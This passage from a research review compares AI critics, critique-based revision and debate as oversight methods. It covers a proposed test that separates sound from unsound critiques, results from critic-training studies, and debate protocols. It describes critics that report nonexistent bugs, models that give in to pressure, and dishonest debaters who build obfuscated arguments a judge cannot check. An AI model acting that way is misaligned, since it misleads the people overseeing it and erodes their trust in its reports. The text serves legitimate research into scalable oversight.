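A critique could also lead to a correct revision without the model using the reason it gives. Suppose the critique correctly points out that the third line of a proof divides by 4 instead of 2. The word "error" might trigger the model's general habit of starting again, and the new attempt might happen to be correct. In that case, any other complaint would have had the same effect.

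Philosophers have tried to rule out such cases in several ways. Kevin McCain counts only direct causes as reasons, roughly those that would still make a difference if everything else relevant stayed fixed. Seeing Sylvia doesn't qualify, because the pain is what directly causes the belief about the leg. But McCain's rule also excludes the early premises of a long argument from a person's reasons for its conclusion. Ru Ye, in *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing*, requires that the reason cause the belief because the person believes that the reason supports the belief. *Epistemic basing relation* (Bondy 2017) describes a different approach, on which a belief rests on a reason if the person is disposed to revise or drop the belief on losing the reason.

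These accounts differ on what the right route is. But McCain's account and the one Bondy describes both suggest an experiment, which is to remove the good reason, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reasoner still changes its mind.

### Persuasion and manipulation

The difference between moving people with reasons and moving them in other ways is also central to the philosophy of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) explains that philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from coercion and from rational persuasion, which offers people reasons. In some theories, manipulation bypasses or damages the target's reasoning, as subliminal advertising supposedly does. In others, it is trickery, as when Iago deceives Othello, or pressure short of coercion, as when a doctor makes clear that she will be upset if a patient refuses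 a drug.

The theory that manipulation is trickery leaves out nagging, which is neither hidden nor deceptive, and the theory that it is pressure leaves out misdirection, which needs no pressure. Defining manipulation as all non-rational influence would include dressing up for a job interview. AI critics can produce text that resembles trickery, such as an invented trace of a program, or pressure, such as repeated insistence that a correct answer is wrong. The answering model might give in even though the critic may not intend to manipulate anyone.

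The philosopher Claudia Mills wrote that manipulators see reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, points out that good reasons can be used this way too. He imagines someone who intends to tell you an outrageous lie in two months and spends the time giving you sensible advice and sound arguments to win your trust, but has to leave the country before telling the lie. Gorin thinks they were manipulating you all along, even though you had good reason to accept what they told you.

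In Gorin's example, the manipulator cares only about the effect of the arguments, but you respond to their quality. A critic can likewise aim only at an effect while the recipient responds to the quality of the criticism. Xie and colleagues rewarded their critic when the revised program passed its tests, so training favoured critiques for their effects. The answering model may still have changed its programs because the critiques contained good reasons. Experimenters can find out only by examining how the answering model responds.

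### A test that compares sound and unsound critiques

Asking the model why it changed its answer won't settle this. Davidson points out that people can be wrong about their own motives. Someone may believe they poisoned Charles to save him pain when they actually wanted him out of the way. The models that silently recovered from inserted mistakes gave no reason for the correction.

Experimenters can instead write pairs of critiques that match in tone, length and stated source, with only one critique in each pair being sound. *Discrimination* is the model's revision rate after sound critiques minus its revision rate after unsound ones.

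Suppose a model must find the total price of an £80 coat with 20% off, plus £5 for delivery. The model subtracts £20, adds £5 and answers £65, but the right answer is £69. A sound critique might read, "Step 1 is wrong. It takes off £20, but 20% of £80 is £16." A matching unsound critique might read, "Step 2 is wrong. It adds £5, but the discount cuts delivery to £4."

Both critiques are about the same wrong answer because, if sound critiques always went with wrong answers and unsound ones with right answers, a model could do well just by sticking to the answers it was confident about. Experimenters also need to look at what the model changed. After reading the false complaint about delivery, a model might recheck the whole sum and find the real mistake in step 1. It would then have revised its answer without accepting the bad argument.

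Suppose that a model revises after 70% of sound critiques and 65% of unsound ones. Its discrimination is only 5 percentage points, which suggests that it responds almost entirely to pressure. If another model revises after 70% of sound critiques and 10% of unsound ones, its discrimination is 60 points. If the sound and unsound critiques match in other respects, the good reasons must account for that difference. An experiment that used only sound critiques would have given both models the same score.

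A small gap could also be due to chance. With 100 critiques of each kind, a 5-point difference would be well within the margin of error, and ruling out chance at the usual 95% level would take nearly 700 of each kind. For a 60-point difference, 100 of each would be enough.

Psychologists use a related measure from signal detection theory, which studies how well people or machines distinguish a signal from noise. As *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) explains, the theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell signal from noise, from bias, the tendency to report a signal. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to people who receive advice from an AI. Accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. The standard measure of sensitivity is

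d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. If revising after a sound critique is a hit and revising after an unsound one is a false alarm, rates of 70% and 65% give a d′ of about 0.14, while 70% and 10% give about 1.8. Suppose a sterner tone raised the rates of 70% and 65% to 90% and 87%. The model would revise far more often, but d′ would barely change, because the model would be hardly any better at telling sound critiques from unsound ones.

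Changes to a prompt can shift bias in this way. In *Represented but misread* (2026), language models judged whether texts were written by an AI. Changing the order of the answer options shifted the models' threshold for choosing an answer by an average of 0.78, but changed d′ by only 0.16.

A model that never revises resists all bad criticism but still scores zero on discrimination. Seven AI judges in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) had a similar weakness. They kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should have made no difference, but responded to only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed their verdicts.

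Experiments on human persuasion have long varied reasons and other influences separately. Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (1983), showed students a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments and with either sports celebrities or ordinary citizens endorsing the product. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who were highly involved with the product, while the choice of endorsers mattered more to those who were less involved. A language model's discrimination might also vary with the situation, so one score may not describe the model in all cases.

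However, as *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) points out, Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if it led people who thought about it to have mostly favourable thoughts. By that definition, a fallacy could count as strong if most people found it convincing. Experimenters who want to measure discrimination have to establish soundness independently, for instance by running the code or checking the arithmetic. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (2025) did something similar with AI reviewers, comparing edits that broke a paper's reasoning with edits that left it intact.

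### What the test leaves out

A defender of the own-judgement view could accept the results of such a test and still deny that it measures judgement. A program that checks formal proofs distinguishes valid ones from invalid ones almost perfectly, but it doesn't seem to make up its mind about anything. Boghossian's gloomy man also reacts to the content of his thoughts without taking one as support for another. On Ye's theory, a belief rests on a reason only if the reasoner believes that the reason supports it and the reason has its effect because the reasoner believes this. A high score shows that the critique's soundness made a difference, but not that the model took the critique to support the change.

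Discrimination is also an average over many critiques. Even if a model revises after 70% of sound critiques and only 10% of unsound ones, it might have made some of the revisions in the first group after any complaint, and the average doesn't show which ones. Experimenters also can't match sound and unsound critiques in every respect other than soundness. If the sound ones tend to use more precise wording, a model might respond to the wording without following the argument.

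The test also doesn't measure sensible trust. Suppose a pupil can't understand a teacher's corrections but accepts them because the teacher is usually right. The pupil will accept the occasional bad correction just as readily and so will show zero discrimination, even though Burge's Acceptance Principle counts such trust as reasonable. To detect this trust, experimenters would have to vary the source's track record instead of the argument, as Kumaran and colleagues did with their invented adviser.

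Someone on Yudkowsky's side would ask what a model with high discrimination still lacks. If the missing judgement is a further process inside the model, researchers can look for it, as they did for the pattern behind silent recoveries. If it is not a process, it looks like the ghost in the machine again. A defender of the own-judgement view could reply that judgement is a process for which we can hold the reasoner responsible, and that no revision rate can establish that responsibility. This disagreement affects whether we should call a revision the model's own, but not how many errors the model corrects or how many right answers it gives up when a critic is wrong.

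## The view that a separate critic supplies what the model lacks

Engineers who build critics argue that a model often gets something wrong because it lacks something specific, such as a fact, a test result or the location of a mistake, and that a critic can add this to the text the model reads. For example, if a critic points out that empty size boxes broke the file filter on a web page, the model can fix the filter. The fix works for the page's users whether or not the model grasped the reason in Boghossian's sense. These engineers mostly leave aside whether a model has judgement of its own.

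### Why finding a fault can be easier than avoiding it

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) argue in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* that a critic can find faults that an equally capable model couldn't avoid, because recognising errors is easier than avoiding them, just as checking a solution is easier than finding one. This is their answer to an objection they raise themselves, that a model that understood its flaws might have avoided them.

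One of their test tasks shows the difference. The model gets a list of conditions about nine true-or-false variables, such as "g is false, or f is true, or a is true", and must choose values that satisfy every condition, out of 512 combinations. A critic only has to find one condition that the answer breaks, and it can check each condition by looking at three values. If the answer sets g to true and f and a to false, it breaks the condition above, and the critic can point this out without knowing which combination works. The answering model still has to find that combination, because setting a to true might break a different condition.

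The gap is probably smaller for other tasks. To judge whether a summary leaves out anything important, for example, a critic has to read and understand the whole text, which is much of the work of summarising it.

### Critics from 2022 to 2024

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise one aspect of a story or article, criticise the summary and revise it. Reviewers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more faults than reviewers who worked alone. The reviewers with critiques might have been accepting any plausible complaint, so the researchers also used summaries in which someone had deliberately hidden a flaw. Reviewers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it.

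The benefit to the models themselves was less clear. Large models improved their summaries by using critiques, but this worked better than rewriting without a critique only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Rewriting without a critique seemed to work at least as well when the model also made several attempts. The models could also identify some summaries as flawed but could not describe the flaws in a critique.

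In *RL4F*, Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023) trained a small critic for GPT-3, which was more than 200 times the critic's size and whose weights they could not change. The critic first learned to imitate example critiques and then received a reward based on the quality of GPT-3's revised answers. One task was to sort words alphabetically, which GPT-3 did correctly 63.7% of the time on its first attempt. After feedback from a critic that had only imitated examples, accuracy fell to 38.9%, probably because the examples covered artificial mistakes and not the ones GPT-3 makes. With the reward-trained critic, accuracy reached 66.1%, but the fixed instruction "Improve the answer" did almost as well, at 65.9%. With accurate reference critiques it reached 75.9%, so GPT-3 could improve its answers when the criticism was good.

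Sometimes a model lacks information that it cannot get by rereading its answer. In *CRITIC*, Gou, Shao and colleagues (2023) let models check their answers with a search engine, a Python interpreter or a program that scores text for toxicity. The same model wrote the answer and the critique, but the tool's output gave it new information. ChatGPT's accuracy on one set of factual questions rose from 51.8% to 62.0% with the search engine, but only to 55.2% when it criticised its answers without searching. Using the toxicity scorer cut the chance of a toxic continuation from 19% to 4%, while using ChatGPT's own toxicity ratings instead slightly raised it.

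Tools made less difference in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 72.5% to 78.2% with the interpreter and to 77.0% without it. An older OpenAI model got worse on another set of word problems, with or without the tool. Gou and colleagues also used the answer key to have ChatGPT revise only its wrong answers. Its accuracy on the factual questions then reached 69.6% instead of 62.0%, which suggests that revising right answers had lowered its accuracy by several points.

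OpenAI built its next critic, CriticGPT, to help the people whose ratings it uses to train ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code ChatGPT had written and to describe each bug. The contractors then rated several critiques of the altered code. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had caught it. A second model learned to predict these ratings, and CriticGPT's training favoured critiques with high predicted ratings.

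CriticGPT caught far more of the inserted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code themselves. The contractors typically had five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT also found problems outside programming. When it criticised answers that a first rater had called flawless, a second rater who read the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the answer had a substantial problem. Second raters who had no critique marked down only 6% of such answers to a similar degree.

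However, CriticGPT also reported nonexistent bugs and trivial problems much more often than the human reviewers did. Critiques with more claims identified more real bugs but also more false ones. McAleese and colleagues could shift this balance by generating many critiques and changing how much they favoured longer ones, but they did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments and deleted the bad ones were about as thorough as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs. When a model revises its answers automatically, nobody deletes the bad comments first, so every nonexistent bug reported could spoil a right answer.

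### Rewarding verdicts and advice separately

Akyürek and colleagues rewarded their critic according to the revised answer, and so did Xie and colleagues, whose critic helped Qwen2.5-Coder with its programs. Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-RL*, found that this kind of reward can produce critics that are too timid or too aggressive. They tried three versions on GSM8K:

- The critic gets 1 point if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
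- The critic gets 1 point for a repair, loses 1 for spoiling a right answer and gets 0 if nothing changes.
- The critic gets 1 point for a repair, 0.2 if a right answer stays right and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

Under the first two schemes, critics learned to leave answers alone, so they spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at repairing wrong ones. The scheme with the 0.2 made a repair worth five times as much as leaving a right answer intact, so critics lost little by challenging right answers. They caused more repairs but didn't lower the harm rate. Under every scheme, the critic became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones and worse at recognising the other.

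Xi and colleagues therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic reads a problem and an answer, assesses each step and gives a verdict on the whole answer. It earns a point if the verdict agrees with the answer key, and no revision takes place. In the second stage, the answering model revises its answer using the critique, and the critic's reward becomes

reward = (1 if the revised answer is right) + β × (1 if the verdict was right) − penalty for drift

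where β is a fraction that sets how much the verdict still counts. The penalty grows as the critic moves away from what it learned in the first stage, which discourages it from giving up accurate verdicts in pursuit of more repairs.

The critics were compared on MATH (competition problems), GSM8K and AQuA (multiple-choice algebra questions). The answering model and the critic both started from the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so the critic had no advantage in size.

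| Critic's training | MATH accuracy | Correct verdicts on MATH | GSM8K accuracy | AQuA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 45.7% | – | 75.7% | 63.4% |
| Imitating example critiques | 51.8% | 67.6% | 78.8% | 59.5% |
| Reward for the revised answer only (Xie and colleagues' method) | 53.9% | 71.4% | 81.4% | 65.0% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 87.7% | 65.8% |

On MATH, Critique-RL also did slightly better than SCoRe, which trains the answering model to correct itself and scored 56.5%. Xi and colleagues had first trained the answering model to follow critiques faithfully, so the gains might be smaller for a model without that training.

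The critic helped stronger models less. It raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model from 79.1% to only 80.3% on a set of 500 MATH problems. A DeepSeek reasoning model improved more on TheoremQA, a set of university-level problems, from 21.6% to 30.4%. But a critic that had only imitated examples raised the same model to 29.8%, though its verdicts were right 24% of the time, compared with 51% for Critique-RL. Accurate verdicts therefore can't explain most of that gain, and a second attempt might have produced much of it regardless of the critique.

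### Crediting a critique only if the model uses it

Another weakness of rewarding the critic for a better revision is that the improvement may have nothing to do with the critique. A model might ignore a sound criticism of its story's ending and happen to write better dialogue. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward intended to exclude such cases in creative writing and research reports, which have no answer key.

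The first experiment tested whether larger critics give more useful advice. A judge model rated the larger critics' critiques more highly, but the answering model often followed them less closely, and its revisions improved only slightly more. In one case, two critics critiqued the same martial-arts story by Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. The smaller critic suggested a few separate changes, such as adding a former rival, and Qwen3-8B made most of them. The larger critic recommended reworking the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending together. The judge rated this critique higher, but Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and left the rival unconnected to the climax.

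Kim and colleagues call their reward TAIScore. For each piece of writing, the critic produces four critiques, and the answering model writes a separate revision from each. A judge model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, reads the instructions, the original, the critique and the revision. It rates whether the critique identifies a real weakness, whether the revision follows the critique, whether the criticised aspect has improved and whether the result still fits the instructions. It then gives an overall score from 1 to 10. Training makes the critic more likely to write critiques that score above the average of their group of four. Because all four concern the same text and go to the same model, a critique doesn't score above the average just because its task was easy.

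Qwen3-8B's first drafts scored 72.3 out of 100 on WritingBench, a test of writing ability. Its revisions scored 75.1 with critiques from a TAIScore-trained critic of the same size, and 73.8 with critiques from gpt-oss-120B, a much larger model. They scored 74.4 with a critic rewarded only for better revisions, and 74.2 with one rewarded only for good-looking critiques. With critiques written for a different text, the revisions scored only 72.9, so the specific content of the criticism mattered.

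The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B to prefer its improved revisions over its first drafts, which raised the score of its unaided writing to 76.0. Alternating this with further training of the critic raised the score to 76.7. A critic that had practised on a smaller Llama model helped less, with a score of 74.6, which supports the idea that a critic should supply what the particular model can use.

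The method depends heavily on the judge. An obedient model follows bad advice as readily as good advice, so only the judge's assessment of the critique and the resulting text can keep bad advice from being rewarded. When Claude Opus 4.8 scored 800 of the revisions, it agreed with gpt-oss-120B on the best critique for 89.5% of prompts, counting ties as agreement. This makes it less likely that the reward reflects one judge's quirks, but two language models may miss the same errors.

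### Weak critics of stronger models

If a critic only has to supply what is missing, it might be able to help a model that is better at the task than the critic is. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with two pairs of models. In one, Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions. In the other, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition.

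The strong model answered each question, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. With one attempt per question, this raised accuracy from 50.5% to 52.0% on GPQA Diamond and from 61.6% to 72.1% on IFEval. Accuracy on AIME rose from 71.7% to 75.0%, a difference of two problems, although the weak model could solve only 40% of the AIME problems by itself.

Jin and colleagues also repeated the process up to 16 times and counted a question as solved if any of the final answers was right. To test whether critique quality mattered, they had Phi-4 revise all 16 of its answers to each question using a single critique. The "best" critique was one that had accompanied a change from wrong to right, and the "worst" one that had accompanied a change from right to wrong, where such critiques existed. They also tried a critique chosen at random.

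| Critique given to Phi-4 | GPQA Diamond, 16 attempts | IFEval, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.8% | 77.8% |
| A new weak critique of each answer | 90.4% | 90.8% |
| One "best" critique, reused | 92.4% | 90.9% |
| One random critique, reused | 87.4% | 88.5% |
| One "worst" critique, reused | 83.3% | 88.0% |

On GPQA Diamond, the worst critiques eliminated the benefit, so the content of the weak model's critiques mattered. On IFEval, scores were about 10 points higher with even the worst critiques than with no critique. Much of that gain may come from rereading the instructions, but the experiment didn't test revision without a critique, which would have shown how much.

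Counting a question as correct if any of 16 answers is right also overstates the benefit of a method that makes answers more varied. On a multiple-choice test, a model that keeps changing its answer will eventually pick the right option, and changing right answers to wrong ones doesn't lower its score as long as one of the 16 is right. This may explain why critiques added nearly 7 points on GPQA Diamond with 16 attempts but only 1.5 points with one.

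Revising also doubled the number of answers the strong model wrote, so eight rounds with critiques took as many answers as 16 attempts without them. When the number of answers was equal, scores were still higher with critiques on GPQA Diamond (86.4% against 83.8%) and IFEval (88.1% against 77.8%). On the AIME problems, the score was lower by one problem (85.0% against 86.7%).

### Training the strong model on the critiques that survive

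Jin and colleagues then tried to make the improvement permanent. For each training question, the strong model wrote eight answers, the weak model criticised each one, and the strong model revised them. A critique had to pass two filters:

- **Outcome:** the revised answer is correct.
- **Rubric:** the critique is relevant and useful as guidance for revising the answer.

The rubric is used because a revision can be correct even when the critique was vague or irrelevant. The outcome filter doesn't require the original answer to have been wrong, so a critique can also pass if the answer was already correct and stayed that way.

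The training compares the strong model with itself. One copy reads the question and the critique, while the other reads only the question. Both then go through the original answer piece by piece, and at each point both assign probabilities to what could come next. Training adjusts the copy without the critique to reduce

the sum over all pieces of KL(probabilities without the critique ‖ probabilities with the critique)

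where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If the critique makes a faulty step less likely, the model learns to make that step less likely even when there is no critique. It then writes new answers, the weak model criticises those, and the cycle repeats.

On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% and stayed there until the end of training. The results for science questions were weaker. Jin and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic on 129 questions and tested it on 121 others. Its average accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but ended at 39.3%. The researchers found the peaks using the same questions on which they report results, so the peak figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

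### Tasks with no answer key

The weak critic in these experiments did not need the right answers, but Jin and colleagues needed them to apply the outcome filter and to identify the "best" and "worst" critiques. They want to help people supervise models on tasks that are too hard for the supervisor to judge, where nobody could apply the outcome filter. That would leave only the rubric, which checks whether a critique looks useful. Kim and colleagues found that rewarding critics for good-looking critiques worked less well than checking what the critiques did. Where an answer key exists, developers could train the strong model on it directly, but Jin and colleagues did not compare their method with this alternative.

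Critique-RL needs the answer key only during training. Its critic can then work on problems without supplied answers, and it helped on two problem sets it had not trained on. Accuracy rose from 80.3% to 89.7% on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and from 19.4% to 21.4% on TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, physics, engineering and finance. The problems in both sets have definite answers, so these results don't show whether a critic trained on checkable problems would give sound advice on something like a legal argument.

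Developers can also replace the key with another model. Xi and colleagues did this for news summaries, using a model trained to predict which texts people prefer. The summaries' average score rose from 19.7 to 20.8, but the same model provided both the training reward and the final score. The gain shows that the summaries suited that model better, but people might not prefer them. Developers could also add critics of the critics, but these would also need some way to judge correctly.

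CriticGPT's training avoided part of the problem by using bugs that contractors had inserted deliberately. A contractor who inserts a bug knows where it is, even without knowing whether the rest of the program is correct. These bugs reliably test whether a critic can find faults, but McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that they may differ from the ones models make. The drop in GPT-3's sorting accuracy shows how much such a difference can matter.

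Finding out whether a change to a machine-learning system helps is expensive, because researchers usually have to train the system again. In *Verify Less, Evolve More*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained critics to predict the result from a description of the change. They had about 28,000 examples with outcomes from real runs, and kept about 1,500 for testing. Their larger critic correctly predicted whether a change would help, hurt or make no difference 63.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for Google's much larger Gemini 3.1 Pro.

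They then had Gemini propose 16 changes at a time and let a critic choose which one to test. With 30 test runs per task, the average score on a set of machine-learning tasks was 38.8 without a critic, 39.9 with Gemini as the critic and 41.5 with their smaller critic. The critic doesn't repair the proposals, and it is wrong more than a third of the time. But a bad choice wastes only one run, because the system keeps a change only if the test shows an improvement.

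## The view that debate and recursive critique make persuasion follow the truth

Usually no test can expose a critic's mistake about a legal argument or a policy proposal, so a person or a model has to judge whether the critic is right, and may be persuaded by a false critique. Advocates of debate accept that an argument can sway a judge whether or not it is true. They propose having a second model argue against the first, under rules that make honesty the best way to persuade the judge.

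### The debate game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the basic game in *AI safety via debate*. Two models see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which model gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and the models are trained to win. They may give the same answer, so the rules don't force either to defend a falsehood.

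Suppose two models, Alice and Bob, debate before a judge where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Alice says that Bali is impossible because the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might favour Bali at first, switch to Alaska after hearing about the passport, and return to Bali after Bob's reply, so the debate should stop only when neither model predicts that another statement would change the judge's mind. Alice also can't switch to Hawaii mid-debate, because that would concede that Bali is better than Alaska.

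The judge in this example hears nothing about beaches or the weather. A complete case for either destination would include every argument, every reply and every reply to a reply, which form an enormous tree. A debate follows only one branch. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go, in which a beginner can't assess a professional's move but can see who has the higher score at the end. If both players are strong, one game is evidence about all the others they could have played, since a player with a better reply would have used it.

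The proposal rests on the claim that in debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, lying models tend to lose, and training pushes both models towards honest answers. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can settle whether it is true in a particular setting. The proposal also requires debaters of similar strength, which developers can get by using the same model on both sides. Once training is over, the model can answer questions without a debate. In this form, debate improves a model's later answers by changing its weights, not by revising individual answers.

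### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers to show how a debate can shrink a large question. In a small version, the question is how many of the numbers from 0 to 15 are prime. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13), but Alice, one of the debaters, says seven. Alice must then split the range in half and give a count for each half. Bob, the other debater, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice must split that one.

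1. Alice counts four primes from 0 to 7 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the three.
2. Alice counts one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob disputes the two.
3. Alice counts one prime from 12 to 13 and one from 14 to 15. Bob disputes the count for 14 and 15.
4. Alice says that 14 is not prime but 15 is. Bob disputes 15.

The judge notices that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. Alice could have hidden the extra prime somewhere else, but the counts for the two halves must add up to the disputed total, so if the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too. The judge only has to do some addition and test one number. For a range of about a million numbers, the debate would take 20 steps instead of four.

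Debates about practical matters can narrow in the same way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a hypothetical example in which one model reviews another's code. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value, and the programmer traces the function to show that it doesn't. The reviewer disputes one step, which calls a software library. The programmer cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the rest of the code.

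Such rules would make it harder for a critic to mislead the judge by inventing a faulty trace of a correct program. The critic would have to commit to one step, such as the value of a variable after a certain line, and the judge could check it.

### How much a limited judge could settle

Irving and colleagues also ask what a judge of limited ability could settle in principle. They replace the human with a computer program that runs in *polynomial time*, which means that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. They then assume that both debaters play perfectly. The judge can settle harder questions as the debate gets longer:

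| Statements in the debate | What the judge can settle | Class of problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | Questions the judge can answer alone | P |
| One | Whether any solution passes the judge's check | NP |
| Two | Whether any proposal survives every possible objection | Σ₂P |
| A number that grows polynomially with the question's length | Whether one side can win a long exchange of moves and replies | PSPACE |

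PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples include finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns and simulating a physical process for more steps than any judge could follow.

The judge may also need to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a computation and Bob points to one wrong step. If the computation uses a million logic gates, Bob needs about 20 bits to identify the wrong one. The judge reads those bits and three more, which give the gate's two inputs and claimed output. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every problem debate can decide efficiently, the number of bits the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

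These theorems assume debaters with unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know which half contains the false count. Working this out is easy for 16 numbers, but the work grows exponentially with the number of digits. Irving and colleagues themselves treat the complexity results as analogies. The PSPACE theorem shows that good play exists, but models still have to learn it through training. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on supervision should centre on learning, though it grants that it is tempting to conclude from the theorem that people could supervise models that solve PSPACE problems.

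Some errors are also hard to narrow down this way. According to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which concerns models trained on feedback from an AI judge, checking an answer can require deriving it again independently. That is much harder than spotting one faulty step, so debate loses part of its theoretical advantage.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

The main theoretical objection came out of debates between people. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often build what they call an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know is wrong although neither can find the mistake.

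Their simplest example is a number made by multiplying two enormous primes. Fast tests can show that such a number is not prime without revealing its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater says that it is prime, splits the possible factors into a lower and an upper range, and claims that neither range contains one. The honest debater knows that one of these claims is false, but identifying which one would require finding a factor, which can take far too much computation. The honest debater therefore has to guess which range to challenge at every split. The debate will almost certainly end at a number that isn't a factor, and the dishonest debater will win.

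The judge can't reject every argument that a single undetected mistake would invalidate, because some honest arguments are like that too. A dishonest debater can claim that an honest argument must contain a mistake somewhere. The judge would have to check a great many steps to tell an honest argument from an obfuscated one, because almost all the steps in the obfuscated argument are also correct.

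Barnes and Christiano didn't think the example about factors would defeat debate in practice, since the honest debater could explain why failing to find a factor proves so little. They were more worried about debates on physics questions, where they found no reliable way to tell that an argument was obfuscated. In their description, a debater builds such an argument by choosing a relevant-sounding subclaim that has about a 50% chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then defends the subclaim in the same way, and so on. After many rounds, the debater either is defending something true or has collected enough false premises to support almost anything.

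This limits what debate can get out of a model that knows more than its judge. An expert may be right to trust an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write an argument for it that a layperson could check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge might be able to trust only arguments in which random checks would find a flaw if the argument were wrong. Such an argument has to be fairly short, or robust enough that only many mistakes could overturn its conclusion.

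### Writing out the whole argument

One answer is to forbid debaters from leaving steps out. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires one debater to write out a complete argument in steps that a person could check. The other can then point to a mistake, and the judge examines only that step. The honest side can win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A debater who claimed that an enormous number had no factors would have to write out a check of every candidate, and could never finish.

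The method also allows for questions on which people disagree. Suppose Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its methods. She has to estimate how likely a person is to agree that the study has the flaw, say 75%. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

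This approach requires a complete argument that the models are able to write. For a large program, this could mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also assume that the debaters can predict human judgements very accurately. When those judgements vary, the judge needs many more ratings unless the final answer does not depend too much on small changes in them.

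### Letting the opponent express doubt

Prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, lets debaters leave steps out again. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true and no longer has to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low.

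The debate continues with that subclaim. In each round before the last, Alice earns points in proportion to the gap between Bob's earlier estimate for the disputed claim and what Bob's new estimates imply about it, but only if she names the gap's direction correctly. In the last round, the scoring is the same, but the gap is between Bob's estimate and a human judgement.

Suppose Alice claims that a very large number has no factors in any of ten ranges. One range does contain a factor, but neither model knows which. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever subclaim Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If Alice splits that range into ten more, Bob's estimates are off by about one point, so she can't gain much without knowing where the factor is.

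The same rules can defeat a correct argument, however. If all ten subclaims were true, a dishonest Bob could give exactly the same estimates, and Alice could again show an error of only 10 points. The rules can't distinguish the two cases, so they reject both arguments. An honest Alice needs an argument whose conclusion would survive small errors in its parts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this property *stability*. A step is ρ-stable if

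chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

whenever each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong. If ten subclaims must all be true, ρ is 10. If the conclusion is that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do, ρ is 4 no matter how many studies there are.

Stability is needed only for true claims to be accepted. Without it, Bob can still defeat false claims, so the method errs on the side of rejecting too many claims. Alice must also know the answers to the subclaims. The guarantee holds only on average, so although training rewards the models for being right on most questions, the judge's verdict in a particular debate can be wrong.

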